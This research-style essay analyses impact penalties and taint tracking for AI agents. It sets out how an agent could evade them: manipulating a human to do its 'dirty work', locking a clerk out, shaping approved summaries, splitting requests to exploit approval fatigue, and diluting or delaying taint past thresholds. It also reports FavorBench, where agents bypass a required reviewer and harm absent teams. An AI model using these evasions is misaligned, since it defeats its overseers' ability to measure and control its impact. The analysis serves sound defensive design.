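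In the stationary case, both parties act repeatedly, but nothing they do changes which actions are available later or what those actions do. H can now watch M and respond. Turner thought that M shouldn't pay for H's right to change its mind, so he compared the real world with one in which M does nothing but H behaves as if it had seen M act:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H \mid \pi_M,\; \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H \mid \pi_M,\; \varnothing)$$

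H's reaction now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The clerk places the order in both worlds, so the penalty covers only the note.

The iterative case, in which earlier actions change later options, is the realistic one. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, bringing it within H's reach, and H then decides to break it. In the stationary comparison, where M does nothing, H tries to break a vase that isn't there, so the vase survives. The formula therefore penalizes M for H's decision.

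Turner's solution was to examine M's plan one step at a time. For each step, M compares stopping just after that step with stopping just before it, and finds the effects that occur only if it takes the step. This comparison can include effects that never happen. For example, if M pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, stopping after the push would break the vase, although the full plan doesn't. The penalty therefore counts only effects that also occur, at the same time, when M carries out the whole plan. The number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of steps and doesn't depend on how many other people are involved.

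### Clinginess or dirty work

Turner concluded that the iterative method solves clinginess, because it penalizes the agent M for its own effects and not for those of the human H. But the measure becomes useless if M can manipulate H, since M can then avoid the penalty by getting H to do its "dirty work", for instance by threatening H. A better model of the human wouldn't remove the problem, because Turner had already assumed perfect prediction.

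He saw impact measures as a continuum. At one end, the agent takes responsibility for everything that follows from its actions, including other people's reactions, and so has reason to take away their freedom to act. At the other end, it takes no responsibility for their reactions, which is safe only if nobody can corrupt those people. Passing taint through every decision corresponds to the first end, and passing it through none corresponds to the second.

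In reply, Krakovna agreed that an incentive to send effects through humans could be very bad. However, she doubted that penalizing an agent for human reactions would necessarily lead it to immobilize people, because immobilizing people is itself a large effect. The penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence over them. She suspected that the real trade-off was that counting human reactions discourages manipulation but can also reward offsetting, where the agent cancels the consequences of its own work to match the baseline.

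Krakovna's argument holds for the routine orders under an inaction baseline. Sending the report changes one variable, while sending it and locking the clerk out changes 14, so the agent leaves the clerk alone. The argument fails under a taint penalty that always passes taint through decisions, because locking the clerk out then reduces the number of penalized variables from 13 to 2. Immobilizing people has a large effect because it prevents what they would otherwise do, and taint tracking mostly misses prevention.

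The argument also depends on what the clerk would have done without the report. If the report prompts the three orders, the inaction-baseline penalty counts 13 variables against the agent when it leaves the clerk alone and 2 when it locks the clerk out, so the agent is clingy under both penalties.

Turner wasn't sure how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without strongly encouraging offsetting. He also doubted that anyone could define manipulation without value judgments. He asked how a measure could distinguish M forcing H at gunpoint to break a vase from M doing something after which H breaks a vase for its own reasons. He had become slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise solution, though he stressed that he had worked on the problem only briefly. He guessed that any solution would either limit what the agent knows at each step of the comparison or use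 something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it.

### How much of an effect passes through other people

Later work on causation gives designers a way to calculate how much of an effect passes through somebody else's decisions. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, use the example of an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can overrule it. A different recommendation might have led to a better outcome because the treatment was better, or because it would have made the clinician respond differently. Their method compares three worlds. For the warehouse note, these are:

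- $W_1$: the agent leaves the note and the clerk responds to it.
- $W_2$: the agent does nothing and the clerk carries on as usual.
- $W_3$: the agent does nothing, but the clerk acts as if the note were there.

If each symbol stands for the number of variables that differ from $W_2$, the total effect splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{W_1 - W_2}_{5} = \underbrace{(W_3 - W_2)}_{4} + \underbrace{(W_1 - W_3)}_{1}$$

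Four of the five changed variables result from the clerk's decision, and the fifth is the note. Passing taint through every decision penalizes the agent for the total, while passing it through none penalizes the agent only for $W_1 - W_3$. This difference is also Turner's stationary comparison, so it has the same problem with the vase. In $W_3$ the human can't break a vase that nobody moved, so the calculation attributes the whole break to the agent.

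*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this split and applies it to a simulated patient whose treatment failed. If the clinician had overruled the AI at one particular step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. Of that effect, 45.6% comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterward, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition. The method then divides the first share between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, as Turner had guessed.

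A designer who had these numbers could decide how heavily to penalize influence that passes through people. Getting them is hard because it takes a causal model of everyone involved and an assumption about how chance affects their choices. Observed behavior alone doesn't determine what people would have done otherwise. The numbers also don't measure whether the influence was proper. If an honest note and a false note lead the clerk to place the same order, the clerk's share is four variables in both cases.

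### Free choices in criminal law

English criminal law has long used something like the improper-influence rule. As the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) explains, another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed. In the leading case, from 2007, a man supplied a drug to somebody who took it and died. The House of Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter if the user is "a fully informed and responsible adult" who takes the drug freely. But if somebody tricks an innocent courier into delivering poison, the law treats the courier as an instrument and the sender as the one who acted.

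The clerk who reads an honest note is like the drug user, and one who reads a false note is like the courier. It is harder to classify a clerk who reads an entirely true note that has a hidden purpose, such as keeping the agent's recorded taint low.

Judges in the *Field* case disagreed about the effect of a hidden purpose. A jury convicted Benjamin Field in 2019 of murdering Peter Farquhar. The prosecution alleged, among other things, that Field gave Farquhar whisky intending him to die. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky but, on the prosecution's account, didn't know what Field intended. In 2021 a panel of the Court of Appeal accepted that not knowing this could make his decision to drink uninformed. It compared him to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion has falsely promised to rescue him.

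A different panel rejected that reasoning in 2026. According to the Court of Appeal's official summary, *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026), a secret intention did not change the act of drinking or make the choice any less free, deliberate and informed. The panel quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. The Supreme Court then unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*.

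Under the 2026 panel's reasoning, taint would stop at a clerk who acts on a true note, whatever the agent's motive. It might pass through the clerk under the 2021 panel's reasoning if the agent's hidden purpose made the order more dangerous than the clerk realized. Senior judges with a full trial record reached opposite conclusions, so an automated judge that has to rule on every note will probably make many mistakes.

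The law can also treat a free choice as ending causation because it can often punish the instigator as an accomplice instead. The Court of Appeal describes scholars who argue that any responsibility in such cases should usually rest on accomplice liability. A taint penalty has no separate charge for accomplices. A designer could imitate one by passing a fraction $c$ of the taint through free decisions. The arithmetic is the same as for a tracker that follows the order through the clerk with probability $c$, so the agent stops preferring an honest note once $c$ reaches 0.65.

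But the same fraction also penalizes the agent for the clerk's routine orders. Sending the report then carries a taint of 1 + 12$c$, which is 8.8 when $c$ is 0.65. Sending it and locking the clerk out still carries a taint of 2. If the lockout doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent does better by locking the clerk out whenever $c$ is above 1/12, or about 8%. In this example, every fraction large enough to stop the agent from using the clerk also gives it a reason to lock the clerk out.

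### Delegating to avoid punishment

People also hand decisions to others when this lowers the penalty they expect. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured this effect in a four-player laboratory game. Player A could divide 20 points, worth about $2.40 each, either fairly (5 for each player) or unfairly (9 each for A and B, and 1 each for the two receivers). A could also delegate the choice to B, who could not refuse. In some versions, one randomly chosen receiver could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

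| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating cut A's punishment for an unfair split by about 70%. It was also A's most profitable option, earning 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. The share of A players who delegated was 17% when receivers couldn't punish anyone and 56% when they could. In a version that people played ten times, that share rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers didn't start punishing delegators more.

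This looks like the warehouse agent switching to notes as λ rises. However, the threat of punishment still reduced unfairness. The reported choices add up to an unfair split in 80% of groups when only delegation was possible, 39% when both delegation and punishment were possible, and 38% when only punishment was possible. With punishment possible, delegation made little difference because B also faced punishment, and most B players who received the decision chose the fair split. The warehouse penalty doesn't apply to the clerk, so only the clerk's own judgment and whatever the clerk's employer enforces restrain the clerk.

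When A could delegate only to a computerized die, receivers took 2.98 points from A for an unfair result, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. So A received less blame even when the intermediary was a random device. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that blame also shifts to a person who can choose only between two unfair outcomes. An automated judge trained on people's intuitions about responsibility might therefore let taint stop too easily at an intermediary.

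Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that a designer could use instead. It divides responsibility among the players in proportion to how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair result. It predicted punishment better than measures based on dislike of inequality or on returning unkindness.

Suppose the clerk had a 10% chance of ordering extra stock, the agent's note raises this to 90%, and the clerk then orders. The agent contributed 80 of the 90 percentage points, or 89%. If the penalty counts that share of the order's four variables plus one variable for the note, it comes to about 4.6, which is more than the 4 for ordering directly. The stock report doesn't affect whether the clerk places the routine orders, so the penalty counts only the report.

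This measure gets both cases right because it is based on the difference the agent made. To use it, the designer must estimate what the clerk would have done without the note, an estimate that taint tracking was meant to avoid. The measure also treats good information and manipulation alike. If an accurate report leads the clerk to place an order, the agent is penalized for most of that order and has a reason to withhold the report or block the clerk.

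### Agents that do each other favors

When the intermediary is another AI agent, it may act without being persuaded. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this with FavorBench, a set of small software projects in which two language-model agents work on separate tasks and share no reward. One agent's task needs a change to a file that the other agent owns. The rules require agents to submit such changes to a reviewer, and the system blocks edits to other agents' files. But the owner can edit its own file without review, and the paper calls it a favor when the owner does this for the other agent.

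Each run had two warm-up tasks with the reviewer available, then ten tasks with no reviewer. Half of those ten were traps, where the obvious change would break software belonging to a team that had no agent present. There was always a safe way to make the change, but the ordinary tests that agents could run did not reveal the damage the obvious change would cause.

Across four models and 400 runs, 58.8% of runs included at least one favor. On trap tasks, 43.7% of completed favors harmed an absent team. GPT-6-Luna did favors on about 70% of tasks. Claude-Sonnet-5.5 did them on about 29%, and its favors almost never caused harm. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the harm rate reached 75% in one condition. In real open-source projects adapted from another benchmark, 95% of runs included a favor, but that test did not measure harm to absent teams.

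The study shows that agents can take this route without any motive to launder, but because none of them faced a taint penalty, it is not evidence that agents launder. If a designer trained the requesting agent under a taint penalty, with a tracker that follows file edits but not messages, a favor would complete the agent's task while leaving taint only on its message. These agents took the route often, so training would have many chances to reinforce it. In 52.2% of favors, the agent had not asked the owner, who saw a request addressed to the reviewer and made the change unprompted.

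In a smaller test with GPT, keeping the reviewer available throughout reduced favors from 54% of tasks to zero and raised the requesting agent's success rate from 54% to 93%. An agent trained under a taint penalty might still prefer favors when a reviewer is available, if reviewed changes count toward its taint and favors don't.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce favors, using GPT and 20 runs for each.

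| Condition | Tasks with a favor |
|---|---|
| No added rule | 86% |
| Agents may ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% |
| No shared message channel | 20% |
| Agents may make only the changes their own task needs | 0% |

Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped direct requests to owners, but owners still saw the reviewer's requests in the shared channel and acted on them, so the harm rate barely changed. The rule that restricted owners worked completely, and they still finished their own tasks. A designer who can't track taint through a second agent may therefore be able to limit what that agent does for others.

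Sharing a channel also makes tracking harder. If a designer tracked the requesting agent's influence with FIDES's rule, which combines all the labels in a model's context, one message from that agent in the channel would mark every later edit by everyone who read it. The penalty would then count its colleagues' unrelated work against the agent, as it does the clerk's routine orders. Removing the shared channel would reduce both favors and this over-tainting.

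Another set of experiments penalized harm directly, with runs made up entirely of trap tasks. Agents earned 10 points for each test they passed, and everyone in the channel lost 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team. Two other versions reported the damage after each task without deducting points. One listed the files responsible, and the other also identified the exact change that caused each failure. Multiplying the favor rate by the harm rate gives the share of all tasks with a harmful favor:

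| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that caused harm | Tasks with a harmful favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Report listing files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Report identifying exact changes | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved harmful favors, mostly because agents found safer ways to help. In one task, an owner who had previously raised a limit for every service instead added a separate setting for the service that needed it. But the penalty came with a running record of the damage, and giving agents the detailed report without deducting any points worked nearly as well. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the information. The agents read about the penalty in their instructions but were not trained on it, so the result doesn't show what long optimization against it would produce.

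The harm penalty is harder to evade than a taint penalty for two reasons. It directly measures damage to the absent teams' software, however the damage was caused. It also penalizes both agents, so the requesting agent can't avoid the penalty by getting the owner to make a harmful edit. That tactic would work against a taint penalty that penalized each agent only for its own edits.

Penalizing everyone can discourage harmless help. In one task, an owner working without the penalty safely extended how long a single service kept its logs. With the penalty, the owner approved the same proposal but made no edit, and the requesting agent kept asking a reviewer who never answered.

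## Points where taint is cleared

The routes described so far work because the tracker misses some of the agent's influence. At a declassification point, the tracker records the influence correctly, but the system then deliberately removes the taint. An agent could therefore use such a point to clear its taint even if the tracking had no gaps.

### Why designers have to clear taint

In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers point out that noninterference rules out much ordinary software, including login routines, payroll programs that publish an average salary, and shops that hand over information after payment. Such programs need a declassification operation, which the paper calls an escape hatch.

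An agent under a taint penalty has a similar problem, because its work is useful only if somebody acts on it. A warehouse manager asks for a stock report so that it will affect what the clerk orders, and the agent shouldn't be penalized for those effects. Label creep is another reason to clear taint at some points.

| Clearing point | What the system does | What the agent may control |
|---|---|---|
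| Human approval | Removes taint from an order once a manager approves it | What the request contains and when it arrives |
| Sanitizing filter | Removes taint from data that passes a check, such as a number in the expected range | Which of the acceptable values it sends |
| Aggregation | Treats an average or total as clean because each input contributes little | How many of the inputs it writes |
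| Time decay | Weakens every mark as it ages | How long it waits |
| Threshold | Drops marks below a cutoff | How thinly it spreads its influence |

Time decay and thresholds are easy to overlook because they clear taint without anyone deciding to. A designer might add them just to save memory or reduce false alarms.

### The salary attack

Sabelfeld and Myers use the term *laundering attack* for a program that exploits an escape hatch to reveal more than the programmer intended. Suppose a company with two employees lets a program publish their average salary and nothing else about their pay:

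```
avg := declassify((h1 + h2) / 2)
```

The attack adds one line before the release:

```
h2 := h1
avg := declassify((h1 + h2) / 2)
```

The second salary is now a copy of the first, so the "average" is simply the first employee's salary.

| Program | Salaries are 2 and 3 | Salaries are 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| With the attack | 2 | 3 |

The expression inside `declassify` is the same in both programs, so a reviewer who checked only that expression would approve the attack.

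Sabelfeld and Myers rule it out with a property called *delimited release*. Suppose a program $c$ contains the released expressions $e_1, \dots, e_n$, and it releases each $e_i$ to a security level $\ell_i$. The program is secure if, for every level $\ell$ and every pair of starting memories $M_1$ and $M_2$,

$$\Big(M_1 =_\ell M_2 \;\wedge\; \forall i \in \{i \mid \ell_i \sqsubseteq \ell\}.\; \langle M_1, e_i\rangle \approx \langle M_2, e_i\rangle\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \langle M_1, c\rangle \approx_\ell \langle M_2, c\rangle$$

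Here $M_1 =_\ell M_2$ means that an observer at level $\ell$ can't tell the two memories apart. The next condition requires every expression released to that observer to have the same value in both. If both conditions hold, the observer must see the same results from running the program on either memory, provided both runs finish.

The attack fails this test because the program publishes 2 from one starting memory and 3 from the other, although both contain the same public data and have the same average, 2.5. The definition catches this because it uses the average of the salaries before the program could overwrite them. Sabelfeld and Myers enforce the definition by checking that a program never changes a variable before using it in a release. This check is stricter than necessary. For example, it rejects a program that replaces a secret number with its parity and then releases the parity,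 although this reveals less than releasing the number.

An attacker can also exploit an escape hatch by using it repeatedly. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals whether it holds enough money for a purchase. Suppose it holds 5 units. The attacker's first purchase, for 4, succeeds and leaves 1. A purchase for 2 then fails, and a purchase for 1 succeeds. The successful purchases add up to 5, so the three yes-or-no answers reveal the whole balance. Delimited release rejects this program too.

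*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a similar weakness in CaMeL, the agent system that tracks dependencies between values. When CaMeL's monitor blocks an attempt because of a secret, an ordinary retry loop outside the monitor lets the agent try again. Each attempt reveals one bit, namely whether the monitor blocked it. An attacker who can repeat the attempt with different tests can extract the entire secret.

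### Shaping an approved summary

An agent can use the salary attack to hide its influence. Suppose five shelves hold 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 boxes, an average of 80. The purchasing program orders more stock if the weekly average falls below 50. The agent calculates the average from a working copy of the five counts. A manager's approval then clears the average's taint.

If the agent copies 20 into all five entries, the average becomes 20. The manager sees a plausible figure and approves it, so the purchasing program places an order. That night the system deletes the working copy and its marks. The order has changed the usual four variables, but the recorded taint is zero.

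The manager meant to approve the average of the real counts. A designer can enforce this by calculating the average from the counts as they were before the agent changed them, as delimited release does. A simpler rule would forbid the agent from writing to anything that feeds into the average.

Neither rule works as well for a written summary. Suppose the agent reads 40 complaints about suppliers and chooses five to show the manager. It can steer the manager toward a new supplier without changing any of the complaints, and no formula gives the correct five to check its choice against.

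### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for releasing information by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They warn that leaving one of these out is dangerous. In their example, a policy lets a shop reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase but doesn't restrict who chooses the digits. An attacker can therefore ask for different digits each time and learn a 16-digit number in four purchases.

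They suggest that the same dimensions apply to endorsement, the clearing of marks for untrusted influence. For an agent's orders, a designer might use them like this:

| Dimension | Rule for a secret | Rule for an agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| What | Release only the average salary | Clear only this item, quantity and supplier |
| Who | Only the data's owner can release it | Only a manager the agent didn't choose can clear it |
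| Where | Release it only in one part of the program | Clear it only on the purchasing system's approval screen |
| When | Release it only after payment | Clear it only if approval comes before the order goes out |

Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* shows that a rule for one dimension of release can leave another unprotected. A rule that covers only what a program may release accepts a program that publishes a secret before its official release. An agent could likewise place an order on Monday and get it approved on Friday. A rule that covers only where the release happens can't distinguish `declassify(password == guess)` from `declassify(password)`, although the second reveals the whole password. An agent could exploit this kind of rule by adding a second order to a form that the manager had approved for only one.

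The paper's own definition combines the two dimensions by tracking which expressions the program has released so far. Visible results may depend on a secret only after the program has released it.

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose a principle called *non-occlusion*, which says that a legitimate release must not hide an unrelated leak. Delimited release violates this principle. It counts every `declassify` in the program's text, so a programmer can put one in a branch that never runs and leak the same information elsewhere. An auditor would make the same mistake by accepting an order because the purchasing procedure includes an approval step, when the agent took a branch that skips it.

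### Robust declassification

Even a designer who can't specify exactly what a system should release can ask who is able to influence the release. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, require that an attacker affect neither what information a program releases nor whether it releases any. Their simplest example is:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
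```

An attacker who can change `x` controls whether the program releases the secret `z`, and one who can change `z`, perhaps by copying another secret into it, controls what the program releases. The declassification is robust if the attacker can change neither.

To define this formally, they write a program with gaps that the attacker can fill with code. Let $c[a]$ be the program with attack $a$ in the gaps. The program is robust if, for all starting memories $M_1$ and $M_2$ and all permitted attacks $a$ and $a'$,

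$$\langle M_1, c[a]\rangle \cong \langle M_2, c[a]\rangle \;\Rightarrow\; \langle M_1, c[a']\rangle \approx \langle M_2, c[a']\rangle$$

Both symbols mean that the attacker sees no difference between the two runs, but $\cong$ also requires both runs to finish. If an attacker can't tell two memories apart with one attack, they can't do so with any other. An attacker who interferes with the program therefore learns no more than a passive observer.

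A check on the program's code enforces this. A program may declassify a value only if the attacker can't have influenced either the value or whether the program reached the point of declassifying it. This blocks an attack on password checkers in which the attacker submits some other secret as though it were a password, then uses the checker to test guesses about it.

Sabelfeld and Sands describe a counterpart for integrity, *robust endorsement*, in which untrusted data must not influence the decision to trust data. Under an impact penalty, the agent must not influence what the system clears or whether the system clears it. A designer can't apply this rule literally to an order the agent wrote, because the agent has influenced its contents.

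Myers and colleagues offer a weaker standard, *qualified robustness*, for cases like this. Suppose a shop sells two secret documents and lets the customer choose which to buy. The customer influences what the shop releases, but the shop doesn't mind which document it sells. The programmer can therefore mark the choice with an `endorse` operation, and the security analysis then treats the choice as though it could take any value.

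The designer can therefore decide whether to clear an agent's choice by checking whether every option available to the agent would be acceptable. A choice among three suppliers the manager has vetted would pass this test, but a free choice of supplier would not. The agent must also have no control over whether the system reaches the endorsement step, because Myers and colleagues reject programs that give an attacker that control.

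### An agent that drafts its own approval request

Suppose the agent drafts a request for extra stock, and the system clears the taint from the order if a manager approves. The agent influences what the system clears by choosing the item and quantity, and whether the system clears anything by writing the justification and choosing when to ask. The request therefore fails both parts of the robustness test even if it is entirely true, and manipulating the manager would only increase the agent's influence.

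The agent can also exploit the number of approval requests. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many security prompts start approving them without checking. An agent that split one large order into thirty small requests might get them approved this way without writing anything false.

Seip and colleagues built a system, SA-CUA, that makes many of these decisions without human approval. It controls a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One language model plans the work but sees only the trusted parts of the screen. A second model reads the rest but can't act. When the second model finds a value that the planner needs, a component that hasn't seen the value works out the expected value from trusted sources. The system then uses fixed rules to compare the two values and clears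 the one from the screen only if they match.

For example, a user asks for a Python package that prints colored text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. Asking another language model whether this is the right package would be risky, because an attacker could write a name that includes text persuading the model to approve it. If the check is a fixed comparison instead, the attacker can make it fail but can't make it accept a name of their choice.

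In the warehouse, separate software could calculate the shortage from scanner readings that the agent can't alter, then clear the order only if its item and quantity match the shortage. The agent's wording would no longer matter, but the agent could still influence the outcome by not asking, or by waiting until the calculation gave a favorable result.

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in Seip and colleagues' tests. In one set of attacked tasks, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the legitimate work, compared with 95.4% for an unprotected agent and 18.5% for CaMeL-CUA, an earlier protected design. The gap between SA-CUA and the unprotected agent was wider on a small set of ordinary office tasks without attacks, where SA-CUA completed 30.6% and the unprotected agent 58.3%. Some tasks have no independent source to check against. For example, the condition of a used laptop may appear only in the seller's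 description.

SA-CUA sometimes uses the planner's existing knowledge as the independent source for its check. An impact penalty is meant to restrict the planner itself, so using this check with one would let the agent vouch for its own request.

### Thresholds and dilution

A threshold clears taint without anyone approving anything. Suppose the warehouse has a spending account with 100 units of money. Ten come from a refund that the agent arranged, so they are tainted, and the other 90 come from ordinary sales. The designer drops the mark from any payment that is less than 20% tainted. The result depends on how taint spreads when the money mixes:

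- Under the *poison* rule, any contact with tainted money taints the whole account.
- Under the *haircut* rule, every unit carries the average share of taint, here 10%.
- Under the *first-in-first-out* rule, money leaves in the order it arrived and keeps its original mark.

The table assumes that the tainted units arrived first and that the warehouse eventually spends the whole account.

| Rule | Total taint without a cutoff | Total taint with a 20% cutoff |
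|---|---|---|
| Poison | 100 | 100 |
| Haircut | 10 | 0 |
| First in, first out | 10 | 10 if the first payment is for 10 units, 0 if it is for more than 50 |

Without a cutoff, mixing doesn't help the agent under any of these rules. The haircut rule spreads the taint more thinly but keeps the total at 10, while the poison rule raises it to 100. With the cutoff, the haircut rule clears all the taint, and so does the first-in-first-out rule if the agent can combine the tainted units with enough clean ones in a single payment.

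For a cutoff $\theta$, the haircut rule clears $T$ tainted units once the agent mixes them with more than

$$C = T\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}$$

clean units. With $T = 10$ and $\theta = 0.2$, that is 40. To escape the charge for 10 units, the agent has to involve more than 40 units that it could have left alone. A threshold can therefore reward the agent for spreading its influence more widely, which is the opposite of what an impact penalty is for.

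The poison rule avoids this problem, but it penalizes the agent for all 90 clean units. If the agent pays one tainted unit into a large company account, the rule marks the whole account as tainted.

If taint decays over time, the agent can clear it by waiting instead of mixing. Suppose a mark loses half its strength each day, and the designer drops marks below 20%. The agent queues an order to run three days later, when the mark on its instruction has fallen to 12.5% and the order inherits too little taint to count. If each day of delay reduces the reward by 1 point, waiting scores 7 and ordering directly scores 10 − 4λ, so waiting scores higher when λ exceeds 0.75.

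Some agent systems also let a value through if the amount of information it can carry is below a threshold. FIDES, the labeling system built by Costa and colleagues, has an optional rule that lets through yes-or-no answers and choices from short lists, since an attacker can't fit much into them. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether such a value was harmless or a real leak.

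SA-CUA has an optional rule of this kind for on-screen text. It unmasks untrusted text that fits one of 24 patterns, such as a price or a date. The text stays masked if neighboring items in the same row or column would also become visible, because together they might spell out a message. In one test, the rule raised the share of short untrusted items visible to the planner from 5.7% to 60.5%, though it exposed no free text. This may be acceptable when the aim is to block hidden instructions, but Seip and colleagues warn that one bit can be enough to steer a planner.

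### What tainted bitcoin suggests

The names of the three rules come from research on tracing stolen bitcoin, which anyone can follow through a public record of payments. An English court had already applied first-in-first-out tracing to payments from a bank account in 1816, in Clayton's Case. Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed proposed in 2018 that investigators use it for bitcoin.

People responded to tracing by paying for services that mix coins from many owners. In a 2013 study, Möser, Böhme and Breuker sent their own coins through three of these services and tried to trace them. They could trace the coins through BitLaundry but not through Bitcoin Fog or a service run by Blockchain.info. Some of the services routinely handled amounts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

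Owners of clean coins may respond differently, because mixing can leave them with tainted ones. Abramova, Schöttle and Böhme studied this in 2017 with a game-theory model that covered the poison and haircut rules, among others. The model predicted that when everyone could see the quality of each coin, owners of good coins would still be willing to mix them under some conditions. With imperfect information, it predicted that the good coins would eventually disappear from the market and people would mix only the worst ones.

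The warehouse agent may be able to dilute taint more easily than a bitcoin thief can. The thief needs the owners of clean coins to agree to mix them, but the agent needs no such consent to combine clean stock records with tainted ones in a total. Unless the designer restricts what the agent can combine, it may have almost unlimited clean data with which to dilute its influence.

### A warning from criminal law

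US courts also use "taint" for evidence that the police obtained through an illegal search or arrest. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), Chicago police had arrested Richard Brown without a warrant or probable cause. They then gave him the Miranda warning, which tells suspects that they may remain silent and have a lawyer, and he made incriminating statements. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the warning had broken the link between the illegal arrest and the statements. The US Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that if a warning always cleared the taint, police would have an incentive to make illegal arrests, because they could make the resulting evidence admissible just by reading out the warning. Courts must therefore also consider how much time passed, what else happened in between, and how deliberate and serious the misconduct was. The Miranda warning alone would have been a poor clearing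 point because the police control whether they give it, just as an agent might control whether its data passes through a filter.

### How agent systems restrict clearing

An agent might get approval for one thing and then submit another. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) studies how errors in assessing an AI-written answer affect the decision to release it. It also cites a benchmark that measures gaps between checking something and using it, and work on tying an approval to one exact action.

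*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that restricts approvals in this way. When sensitive data needs special permission to leave the system, a person can approve a release that works only once and only before a deadline. The approval covers one process, one recipient and one exact payload, and the system checks these details again just before sending. If the system can't confirm whether the data was sent, it treats the approval as used.

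Approving a release in Agent libOS doesn't change the data's labels, so the next attempt to send the same data needs a new check. The approval also can't make untrusted data count as trusted. Changing a label requires a separate administrative right, and the memory tools available to the model can't request such a change. Messages between processes keep their labels, so the agent can't remove them by passing data to a child process.

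A designer could apply the same separation to an impact penalty. The manager's approval would let the order go ahead, but its four variables would stay tainted, so the agent couldn't use approval to reduce its penalty. However, the agent would also be penalized for orders that the manager wanted, and with a high enough λ it would stop placing them. The designer could add a bonus for approved orders, but this would give the agent a new incentive to obtain approvals.

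In LLMbda, a small programming language for agents by Garby and colleagues, a program can clear taint only through an explicit `endorse` instruction, which raises the data's trust level. Auditors can therefore find every place where this happens, but a programmer can still put an `endorse` instruction in the wrong place. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken the separate protection for secrets.

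*SafeFlow*, the system that tracks taint across groups of agents, holds back risky actions such as sending data outside the system. It removes a label only when such an action meets three conditions:

1. The assigned task needs the action.
2. The task authorizes its target.
3. The action matches none of the forbidden patterns, such as credentials flowing to an outside address.

A language model can point to evidence for these conditions, but its explanation alone can't clear a label. If parts of the system assign different labels, SafeFlow keeps them all.

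These restrictions held up fairly well against attacks in SafeFlow's tests. One test added false claims of authorization to retrieved documents. The share of risky actions that kept their original taint fell from 98.3% to 93.8%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 12.7% to 15.4%. In a separate test, attacks designed to hide taint succeeded 23.0% of the time.

The rules for clearing labels are fixed, but a language model gathers much of the evidence for applying them from messages and tool records. Under an impact penalty, the restricted agent would write many of those messages, and training would reinforce whatever wording made its actions look necessary and authorized.

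## How other side-effect penalties are gamed

Most published impact penalties compare the actual world with a baseline instead of tracking taint, so many of them count an order in full whether the agent or the clerk places it. Agents can evade these penalties too, but by different means. The two best-known designs, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, both measure what the agent could still do after it acts.

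### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues define this measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count as less reachable. If $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r = 1$, the measure ignores distance and gives the agent's best chance of ever getting there.

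The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $x$, compared with the baseline state $b_t$:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(0,\; R(b_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big)$$

Only losses count, so the agent pays nothing for making new states reachable.

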